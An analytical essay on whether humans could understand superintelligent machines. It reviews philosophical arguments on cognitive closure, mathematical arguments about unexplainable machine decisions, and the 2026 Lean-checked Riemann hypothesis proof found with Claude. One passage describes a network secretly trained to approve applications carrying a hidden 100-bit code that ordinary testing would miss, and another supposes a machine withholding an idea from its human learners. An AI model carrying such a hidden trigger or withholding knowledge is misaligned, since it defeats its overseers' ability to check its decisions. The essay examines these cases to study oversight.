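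A mind can also be closed without being able to notice it. McGinn describes an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it might still see that heating a gas raises its pressure and wonder why. David Wolpert (2022), a physicist who studies the limits of knowledge, gives a more extreme example: a paramecium, a single-celled organism that doesn't even have the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether people might be in a similar position towards things they cannot imagine. He points out that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, and that this may reflect how we use language more than how the world is.

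### McGinn's candidate for a closed idea

Mysterians rarely name an idea that humans can't grasp. McGinn comes close, since he thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and that humans will never understand that property.

McGinn considers two ways of looking for the property that explains how experience depends on the brain. When people examine their own minds, they find thoughts and sensations but nothing that reveals how these depend on the brain. When scientists examine a brain, their senses show them things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no such arrangement could explain an experience. Scientists can also infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but he argues that they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and that physical observations only ever require physical explanations. He concludes that inference won't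 lead them to the missing property either.

On this account the explanation might be quite simple, since consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution. People would miss it because of how they form concepts, and even a large increase in general intelligence would not help. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, describes such a mind as "smart in the wrong way". McGinn distinguishes "relative" closure, where another kind of mind could solve the problem, from "absolute" closure, where no possible mind could, and he leaves open which applies to consciousness. A machine that formed concepts much as people do would miss the explanation too, however powerful it was. A machine that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find it easily.

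Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition and not properly an argument. This is a little harsh, since McGinn does argue step by step in his 1989 paper. But in one of the main steps, he invites the reader to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that the reader will fail. McGinn himself mentions that the 17th-century philosopher John Locke believed humans could never have a true science of matter, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

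A second objection is that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure*, argue that being unable to make sense of a theory is different from being unable to discover it. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, but he concludes that humans cannot discover the correct theory.

His better example is much narrower. A person blind from birth doesn't know what it is like to see red, and nobody knows what echolocation is like for a bat. More intelligence wouldn't supply the missing experience. This looks like genuine closure, but a blind physicist can still learn about wavelengths and predict which objects other people will call red. If a machine had experiences (nobody knows whether one could), people might never know what those experiences were like, but they could still follow its physics or its plans.

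### The argument from universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that human thought has no such boundaries. He starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that a single, fairly simple machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same instructions, so a person can run any program too. Deutsch holds that thinking is a kind of computation, and that humans can also create any explanation that any mind can. If so, quality superintelligence would amount to greater speed and memory, and humans could understand anything that other minds could.

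Boudry and colleagues give the example of an adding machine, which can only add, however well it is built. A digital computer has similar ancestors but can run any program that doesn't need infinite resources. Perhaps other animals are like adding machines and humans are like computers. No computer is "more universal" than a universal one, so in that case there might be no further step up from humans, and the comparison with animals would fail.

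The weak point in the argument is the assumption that running a program means understanding what it does. At ten seconds per weight, a clerk could work through the 5,050 weights of the small mortgage network by hand in about 14 hours. She would reach the same decision as the bank's computer, but unless she noticed a pattern along the way, she would know no more than before about why it turned the applicant down.

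The philosopher John Searle made the same kind of case famous in 1980 with the "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to write sensible Chinese answers to Chinese questions. Searle concluded that computers don't understand language merely by running programs. Philosophers still argue about that, but the point here is only that the man hasn't learned Chinese.

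A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand Chinese. Even if that is right, the argument from universality still fails. If a careful nine-year-old simulated a physicist's brain on paper, one step at a time, the child and the paper together might come to understand general relativity, but the child still wouldn't. A cheap pocket computer would also be universal in Turing's sense if it had unlimited memory, yet no one thinks that it can therefore understand anything its owner can. Turing's result implies that people could carry out a superintelligence's thinking on paper, but not that they could understand it.

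The condition "given enough memory and time" can also require far more time than anyone has. If a network uses a trillion weights to produce each word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly 32,000 years per word.

So Deutsch's claim that people can build any explanation can't rest on Turing's work. The best support for it is the history of science, in which people have repeatedly come to understand things that once seemed incomprehensible. When the science writer John Horgan asked him about consciousness, Deutsch replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is Science Infinite?*, Scientific American). The word "worth" makes this hard to test. Unless someone says in advance what makes a thing worth understanding, a defender could dismiss any idea that people failed to grasp as not worth understanding.

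### Whether a wholly alien idea makes sense

Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the notion of alien concepts on different grounds. He ties having concepts to having a language, so two groups have different systems of concepts only if neither can translate what the other says. Suppose explorers on another planet meet creatures that make complicated noises, and one explorer says the noises are a language no human could translate. To have evidence that the noises are speech, the explorers have to credit the creatures with beliefs and intentions. But they can't credit anyone with detailed beliefs without saying roughly what those beliefs are, and doing that is already a start on translating the language.

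The explorer might answer that the creatures' theories are true but untranslatable. Davidson replies that we cannot understand truth in another language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must produce, for every sentence, a statement like this: "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Here, "snow is white" translates the French sentence.

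Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating at all. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had translated that remark correctly.

A related difficulty arises when concepts differ only slightly. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. People can choose between these explanations only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

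Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), an exchange that Edward (2009) describes in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel thinks it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what humans could think about. He asks us to consider people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They will never grasp some truths that other adults can. There could equally be beings as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people.

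The example is effective because we know truths that the nine-year-olds can't grasp. A philosopher in a community of permanent nine-year-olds could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no truths were beyond the community's reach. Edward objects that Nagel never addresses Davidson's actual reasons, in particular the appeal to Tarski. That is fair, but an argument that would lead the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion must have something wrong with it, even if Nagel hasn't said what.

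Edward has a better example, which doesn't require anyone to lack a concept. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players say that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how and demonstrate on the board, but the child still doesn't follow. They try other positions and find that the child can understand only simple ones and will never be able to follow one like this. Yet the explanation uses only ideas the child already has, such as kings and moves.

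A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond that person. Edward points out that Davidson could accept this without contradiction. Even if Davidson's argument is sound and rules out wholly alien minds, it offers little reassurance about machines, because their explanations could still be too long for us to follow. A model trained on human writing already uses human words, and a machine writing a formal proof has to define each new term from earlier ones. Such a proof is translatable in Davidson's sense even if one of its definitions is a million pages long.

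### What tools and other people add

The child in Edward's example has been trying to see the checkmate all at once. If the losing side has three legal replies each time, a forced mate in four has only 27 lines of play. With a notebook, the child could play through them one by one and become certain that the checkmate was unavoidable, though that may not amount to understanding it.

Boudry and colleagues think that arguments for closure go wrong by considering a single unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that make it visible. Similarly, writing extends memory, and mathematics and computers let climate scientists work with models that no one could hold in their head. People also understand things collectively, as physicists do the discovery of the Higgs boson and engineers do a Boeing 747. Since people can keep combining such aids and inventing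 new ones, Boudry and colleagues see no fixed limit to what humans might achieve.

They also distinguish two things that closure might mean. People have "representational access" to part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory of it. They have "imaginative access" if they can also grasp the theory intuitively. A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, shows the difference. Each corner has four coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so it has 2^4 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. People can follow this calculation, but it's doubtful that anyone can picture the shape.

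Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understood it. People still improve with practice. Beginners have to trust the calculations, while experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they know why. They develop this intuition partly through analogies that build on earlier ones. Isaac Newton explained how planets orbit the sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the planets to explain the atom. Rutherford's picture is wrong in important ways and students eventually have to give it up, but it helps them begin to learn the subject.

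All this is good evidence against giving up on a subject because it seems baffling, but much weaker evidence of how many ideas humans could never grasp. A list of ideas that people once found incomprehensible and now understand leaves out any idea that is permanently closed to us, and we might not know enough to notice the omission.

Wolpert also questions whether tools give people new kinds of mental ability or only more of the kinds they have. An ultraviolet detector works because it converts ultraviolet light into something its users can understand, such as a picture or a number. If an idea had no form that a human mind could understand, no tool could convert it into one.

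The distinction between the two kinds of access also makes the optimists' position weaker than it first appears. Boudry and colleagues accept that people might one day have accurate theories that nobody can comprehend, and they would still count this as scientific progress. By that standard, humanity would have representational access to a correct theory printed out by a machine, even if no one could follow it. That might be enough for building things or making forecasts, but it would be little use to someone who wanted to know whether the machine's reasoning was sound.

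### Telling a permanent limit from a slow one

Boudry and colleagues suggest that the limit of human understanding would be more like a swamp than the wall people usually picture. Each step would take more effort than the last, but there would be no point where progress had to stop. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance in science made the next one harder. If progress became hard enough, people could find it difficult to tell whether they had reached an absolute limit.

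Being baffled by an idea is poor evidence that humans can never grasp it. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. A long history of failure to understand something is somewhat better evidence, but McGinn himself calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Nagel describes his own position on mind and brain as fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", so even philosophers with similar views can disagree about whether centuries of failure will end.

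Boudry and colleagues say that a mysterian should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring people any closer to a solution. That is probably impossible, but it is reasonable to ask it of McGinn, who claims to know that humans will never solve the problem. Anyone who claims to know that humans can understand everything has an equally impossible task, since they would have to survey ideas that nobody has had yet. Someone who says only that some ideas might be beyond human understanding doesn't have to prove either claim.

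Better evidence could come from a mind that already had the idea. The chess players in Edward's example could learn something about the child's limits because they understood the checkmate themselves. They tried several explanations, made the positions easier and watched where the child stopped following. Wolpert suggests that our successors might tell us what we were missing. A superintelligent machine could test us in the same way, but it would first have to show that it had an idea worth teaching, for instance by making predictions that no human theory could match. It could then try to teach the idea to many people, with diagrams, simpler cases and years of practice, and test them on problems they hadn't seen. Researchers have already tried something like this on a small scale, with chess ideas they found inside AlphaZero.

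The pattern of results would matter more than whether the students finally succeeded. If they got a little better with every year of study, or if large teams did better than small ones, humans would seem able to grasp the idea, but slowly. If no one improved with any method, and the machine could identify the human ability that was missing, that would be real evidence that humans can't grasp it. It wouldn't be proof, because the machine might be a bad teacher or have a reason to withhold the idea.

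A limit on how quickly people can solve problems can also permanently limit which problems they solve. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them keep solving problems, so if they can't solve it in time, they can never solve it. The same applies to any decision with a deadline. If a machine proposed a plan that depended on an idea humans would need two centuries to learn, the people who had to approve the plan this year would be no better off than if they could never learn the idea.

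## Mathematical arguments that some machine decisions cannot be explained

If a theorem proved that certain machine decisions have no explanation people can follow, it would settle a question that years of teaching might leave open. Yampolskiy says he is looking for this kind of proven impossibility. He gives four arguments about explanation, each borrowed from well-established mathematics, and other researchers have proved related theorems. The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to show that it applies to the decisions of an actual machine.

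### The shortest description of a thing

The first argument needs a measure of how far a thing can be shortened. The University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* compares two strings of 38 binary digits:

A = 01010101010101010101010101010101010101

B = 11100111100000111011100001111001111001

One simple way to shorten a string is to write the length of each run of identical digits. B becomes "three 1s, two 0s, four 1s" and so on, for 13 runs. A has 38 runs of one digit each, so this method makes it longer. A cleverer method shortens A to "01, nineteen times".

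Since the result depends on the method, mathematicians consider all methods at once. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }

Here U is a general-purpose computer, q is a program for it and |q| is the program's length in bits. Choosing a different computer or programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other. That amount could be large compared with a string of 38 digits, but it hardly matters for long strings. A very short program can print a million repetitions of "01", which is a string of two million digits. For the results of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

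### Counting short descriptions

Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A description that saves at least k bits can have at most n − k bits, and the number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1

Each description specifies at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits or more. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in 524,288. In an example from a University of Edinburgh lecture (2025), the chance of shortening a random string of eight million bits (about a megabyte) by even 0.01%, or 800 bits, is around 2^−800. For comparison, the chance that two people picking protons at random from the observable universe would pick the same one is roughly 2^−272.

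Yampolskiy applies this to machines by representing a machine's program and input, which together completely determine its decision, as one long number. A useful explanation has to be simpler than that number but keep all the information relevant to the decision. This makes explaining a form of lossless compression, like making a zip file. Some numbers can't be compressed, so he concludes that some decisions can't be explained. A machine could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he objects that it would then not always make the best decision.

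The count treats all strings as equally likely, but machines aren't built by choosing bits at random. Most possible files can't be compressed, yet the images and videos on people's computers compress very well because, as the University of Edinburgh lecture puts it, humans are not interested in random noise. Machines can also have short descriptions. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. If its engineers had made the training exactly repeatable, a program containing the rules, the training procedure and the starting value of the random-number generator would reproduce every weight, and it would be tiny compared with the list of weights. This doesn't work for large language models, because the program would have to include their training text, which takes up more space than their weights. Their complexity might therefore be much higher.

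AlphaZero's case also shows that compressing something is different from explaining it. The small program would be a short, complete and accurate description of AlphaZero, but it wouldn't help a chess player see why AlphaZero had given up a bishop. Something can also be incompressible without being hard to grasp. Nobody can shorten a typical list of ten random digits, but most people could memorize it in a minute.

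A decision can also have a short explanation even when the full record is incompressible. A program might contain a table of a million random numbers, look up the one next to an applicant's name and reject her if it is odd. The table is incompressible, so the full record is too. But "your number was 4,017, which is odd" is a short explanation that includes everything that affected her.

### Minds with more states

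Yampolskiy's second argument uses the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, but there is no upper limit to the number a mind could have, so some possible minds have far more states than ours. He concludes that a human could never fully understand those minds.

The principle establishes that a person can't have a separate mental state for every state of the larger mind, and so can't hold a complete working copy of it in their head. The conclusion about understanding follows only if understanding requires such a copy.

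A system can have far more possible states than a human brain and still be easy to understand. Suppose that a brain has 10^15 connections, as in de Garis's estimate, and that each stores as much as 100 bits. The brain then has at most 2^(10^17) states. A warehouse with 125,000 blank one-terabyte hard drives can store 10^18 bits, so it has 2^(10^18) possible states. Yet an engineer can understand the warehouse easily, because the same few rules apply to every bit on every drive. The number of states is a poor guide to how many rules a person must learn to understand a system. Understanding a superintelligent mind might take a great many rules, but that would be because of how it was organised, which counting its states would not reveal.

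### Machines of a higher class

The third argument compares people with simple types of computer. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks idealised machines by which sets of strings they can recognise. The lowest, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets match in strings of every length, because it would have to count the open brackets, and there could be more of them than it has states. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has an unlimited stack of notes, though it can read only the top one. But it can't recognise the set of strings made up of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. More powerful machines can, and they also have limits.

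Yampolskiy compares people to a lower class of machine and a superintelligence to a higher one, and argues that we could not recognise some of its explanations. He accepts that no real machine has infinite memory and that people would belong to the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time. But he argues that in practice, because people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to us to have no limit.

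But the theorems about the hierarchy hold only if strings can be of any length. If brackets never nest more than a million deep, a finite automaton with about a million states can check them all. People and machines both have finite memories, so the hierarchy puts them in the same class even if their memories differ in size, and a person can add to theirs with paper. Recognising strings is also a poor measure of understanding. A schoolchild can understand what it means for brackets to match, even though no one can check ten thousand nested brackets in their head.

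In the same paper Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, or about one person in 10^23. There aren't enough people for anyone to score 250, so the lack of such scores isn't evidence of which concepts are out of reach.

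### Decisions as conjectures, explanations as proofs

In his first incompleteness theorem, the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms, then some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in that system. For his fourth argument, Yampolskiy matches each machine decision to a conjecture about whole numbers and each explanation to a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He doesn't claim that the matching preserves the meaning of the decision, only that it is useful for showing impossibility.

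The argument fails because of this concession. If the meaning doesn't have to survive, anyone can number the decisions and match decision n to the statement "n + 0 = n". Each of these statements has a one-line proof, so the same reasoning would show that every decision can be explained. The argument can work only if proving a statement also explains the decision matched to it.

One natural candidate is the statement "this program, given this application, outputs *reject*." If the program did reject the application, a list of its steps amounts to a proof of the statement. The ordinary axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove every true statement of this type. The true statements they can't prove make claims about infinitely many cases, such as that some program will never stop. A decision that a machine has actually reached took a finite number of steps, so Gödel's theorem doesn't stop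 anyone from proving how the machine reached it. (The proof may of course be far too long to read.)

The theorem could matter if an explanation has to show that the decision was correct, as Yampolskiy's ideal explanation, a proof of correctness, would. A decision might be correct only because of some fact about all whole numbers, and that fact might be unprovable. But a statement is unprovable only from particular axioms. Mathematicians can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which is about certain sequences of whole numbers, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but they can prove it using set theory. If a fact has no proof from the axioms that humans and machines share, the machine doesn't have one either. It might have guessed correctly, but it wouldn't have an explanation that humans were too limited to follow.

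### Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond proved a theorem directly about one agent's ability to reason about another. As Charlesworth (2014) explains in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, the theorem concerns halting problems, which ask whether a given program will ever stop. These can be extremely hard. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that such a program would never stop.

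Let A be any agent, such as a person, a computer or a team of both, and let S be a program that tries to solve halting problems. Either may make mistakes. The theorem is that if A "can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of S", then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks "A's capability for solving halting problems". The first phrase has a technical meaning. Working in a suitable formal system, A must be able to prove:

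- for every program P, whether S gives a wrong answer about P
- what S answers about P, whenever the formal system contains a proof of it
- that any answer S gives is an attempt to solve the halting problem it received
- certain further facts that follow from these in at most three simple logical steps.

The proof uses a trick that goes back to Turing. From S, Charlesworth constructs a new program, S′, which runs S on the question of whether S′ will stop. If S answers that S′ will stop, S′ runs forever. If S answers that S′ will run forever, S′ stops. If S never answers, S′ waits forever. So S can't give the right answer about S′. But A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer and, if so, which one. A can therefore work out what S′ does and prove that S fails on it.

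Suppose that S can solve every halting problem that A can. Then A can't make all the required deductions about S, because if it could, it would have found a problem on which S does worse. So no agent can have this kind of complete deductive knowledge of a program that matches its own abilities. Yampolskiy cites the theorem in support of incomprehensibility and thinks it reasonable to conclude that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself.

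Charlesworth more cautiously describes the result as a restriction only on "deductive self-comprehensibility". Even that requires a further assumption, which he takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that to understand a physical phenomenon fully, one must be able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth doesn't take a position on whether the assumption is true.

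The definition is also a strange test of comprehension. A one-line program that answers "it stops" to every halting problem is wrong whenever P runs forever. An agent who could prove, for every P, whether the program's answer is wrong could therefore solve every halting problem, which Turing showed no computer can do. By this standard, no computer could comprehend a program that a beginner would understand at a glance. Charlesworth says that the requirements could be much weaker, and the proof does need only A's deductions about S′. But knowing how a program will respond to one contrived question is much less than comprehending it.

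The theorem also does not prevent people from comprehending a superintelligence in his sense. People who comprehended one could construct one halting problem that they would solve and it would not, but it could still outperform them at everything they cared about.

### Explanations that are hard to find

José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado tried to measure more directly how hard something is to understand. In a 1998 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, they object that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information in something "but not the complexity to understand them". They use "k-incomprehensible" for a string whose good explanations are hard to learn, with a higher k meaning greater difficulty. This is different from being hard to compress or slow to compute. No program can calculate the exact value of k for every string, but for any chosen k, a program can decide whether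 a given string is k-comprehensible.

The 1998 work led to an intelligence test called the C-test, in which people have to continue a series of letters. In examples from *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), the series "a, d, g, j" has difficulty 9, and the next letter is m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has difficulty 12, and the next letter is g, because the series alternates between a, z, y, x, which goes backwards, and a, c, e, g, which goes forwards in steps of two. The difficulty score is based on a time-weighted version of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so one extra point means one more bit of program or twice the running time. In early experiments, people did worse on the more difficult series, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes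 a test for superintelligence that is also based on compression and prediction and doesn't rely on questions designed around humans.

The C-test measures how hard it is to find an explanation, which can be very different from how hard it is to follow one. A person who fails to solve the second series in ten minutes will understand the answer in seconds once told that every other letter goes backwards. Similarly, a machine might discover explanations that no human would have found, and then teach them to people without much trouble. Also, despite its name, a k-incomprehensible string is one that is hard to a certain degree, and the definition doesn't set a level that humans can't pass.

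### Predictors too powerful to prove

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved two theorems about programs that predict. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considers a predictor that reads the digits of an endless binary sequence and guesses the next one each time. It "can learn to predict" the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. Let P_n be the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n. The first theorem is that for some fixed constant c,

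if p ∈ P_n, then K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. For any predictor p, a short program can run p and output the opposite of whatever it guesses. The resulting sequence is only slightly more complex than p, and p gets every digit wrong. If p's complexity were much lower than n, this sequence would be among those p was supposed to learn.

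The second theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express statements such as "p ∈ P_n". For each such system there is a number m such that the system can't prove any true statement of this form when n is greater than m. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor p. It would need only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes just 20 bits to write, so the program could be quite short. But by the first theorem p has a complexity of about a million bits, so no short program can print it. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

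Legg infers that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This limits what people can know about powerful machines, but a program can be easy to understand even if nobody can prove some of its properties. One of Legg's own predictors shows this. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until enough of them have produced output, and predicts the next digit using one that matches the sequence so far. To determine how many to wait for, it has to contain the number of those programs that would go on producing digits forever. The method can be described in a paragraph and works if that number is right, but for large n nobody can prove that it is.

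A complexity of 1,000 bits is also only 125 bytes, or a line or two of text. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so only sequences that keep exceeding this limit require complex predictors. The limit for the 300th digit is already about 2 × 10^90 steps, so no physical process could go on producing such a sequence for long. But the simple predictor would also be far too slow to use, because it has to run a vast number of programs for a vast number of steps. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a predictor fast enough to be useful has to be complex.

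### Explaining by leaving things out

Yampolskiy asks for explanations that are 100% accurate, and in his counting argument he treats any loss of relevant information as a failure. Scientists rarely explain things that way. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers. If someone heats that air in a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin and asks why the pressure has gone up by 10%, a physicist can answer that the molecules are moving faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. This explanation uses two quantities, temperature and pressure, in place of some 10^23 numbers, and adding the path of each molecule would make it worse.

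The field of algorithmic statistics studies this kind of summary mathematically. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) describes the field's aim as defining what makes one statistical model of some data better than another. Roughly, a good model is easy to state, and the data are a typical example of what it covers. By this standard, "eight million tosses of a fair coin" is an excellent model of a record of eight million coin tosses, even though nobody can compress the record itself. The strings at the centre of the counting argument, which are the hardest to compress, are thus among the easiest to explain. Some data have no good model, though a short program that uses random numbers would almost never produce them.

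Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about tasks. A very complex environment can have a very simple solution if the solution only needs to be good enough. Requiring a perfect solution can make the task look much harder than it is, because a minor mistake or inefficiency then counts as failure. Likewise, how complicated an explanation has to be depends on how much error its audience can accept.

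Sometimes people need an explanation that leaves out nothing relevant. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because the differences between individual molecules average out, but the details of a neural network might not. Suppose that someone secretly trained a bank's network to approve any application that contains a certain 100-bit code. "It approves people who are likely to repay" could be an excellent summary of how the network treats ordinary customers, but it would omit the code, which is what the bank most needs to know about. Testing codes at random wouldn't help, since there are 2^100 of them. To rule out such exceptions, the bank would need a proof or an account of the network that included everything relevant, and there is no mathematical guarantee that either would be short enough to use.

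Even a short, exact account of a machine's behaviour might be useless in practice. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) proves that, for any computable time limit, a constant fraction of all compressible strings have no short description that a computer can unpack within that limit. People could therefore perfectly understand a page of rules that determines a machine's behaviour, yet be unable to predict its next decision because working it out from the rules would take longer than anyone could wait.

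## Machine proofs and game moves that people had to work to understand

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and people then had to find out how the proofs worked. The time this takes and the points where people get stuck are more direct evidence about the limits of human understanding than a theorem about idealised machines.

### A proof that nobody had read

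The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If this is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note, which did not contain the proof, and 175,187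 files of computer code totalling 17,374,215 lines. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and that it would be wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. The proof was correct, but even the person who released it could not yet explain it fully.

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later withdrew that figure, saying it was a joke, according to a Futurism article of 28 November. The line count is real, though, and at ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, one person would need about 23 years to read the code.

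### What Lean checked and what people had to check

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean's kernel, a small core program, goes through the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. Someone who forgot this could get a valid proof of a statement about subtraction that differs from the one they meant to prove.

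The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November. (Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics that most work in Lean builds on.) The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons, which answer four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the proof came out:

- Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
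- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a different one? Volunteers made a file with only Mathlib's statement in it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they will never pass a false proof.

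Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran similar checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 smaller definitions and results, and that a second kernel checked all of them without finding an error. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

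J. L. Nielsen argued in a manuscript that the proof was invalid because some of the conditions it uses are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audited the code in response. A trivial condition in the final statement would be a serious problem, because the theorem might then establish almost nothing. A trivial condition in the middle of a proof is harmless, because later steps can use only the trivial fact it establishes, and the kernel would reject them if they needed more.

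None of these checks required anyone to know why the theorem is true.

### From 17 million lines to a written argument

On 25 November Luke Sernau posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, made with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, some 220 times fewer than the original. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in all, and Alpöge's total seems to include every line, so a factor of about 150 is probably the fairer comparison. Sernau also posted a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. It is about four times as long as the compact one, which fits the earlier point that compressing something is different from explaining it.

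The length of a formal proof is also a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. In September 2026, as Fukui notes, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with more than 13 million lines. Experts have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, when it was published in two papers that filled one issue of a journal. Those papers could cite earlier results that a formal proof has to spell out. Seventeen million lines of Lean might likewise contain an argument that specialists could learn in a reasonable time.

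The outline is certainly not beyond people. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps, beginning with an estimate about primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum covers every n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. The sum depends on exactly where the primes are, while the other two terms subtract its expected size. For y = 10, the sum is 9.11 and its expected size is 7.25, so G(10) is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) has to stay near log 2π, or about 1.84, and can stray from it by at most about 0.046 times the square root of y.

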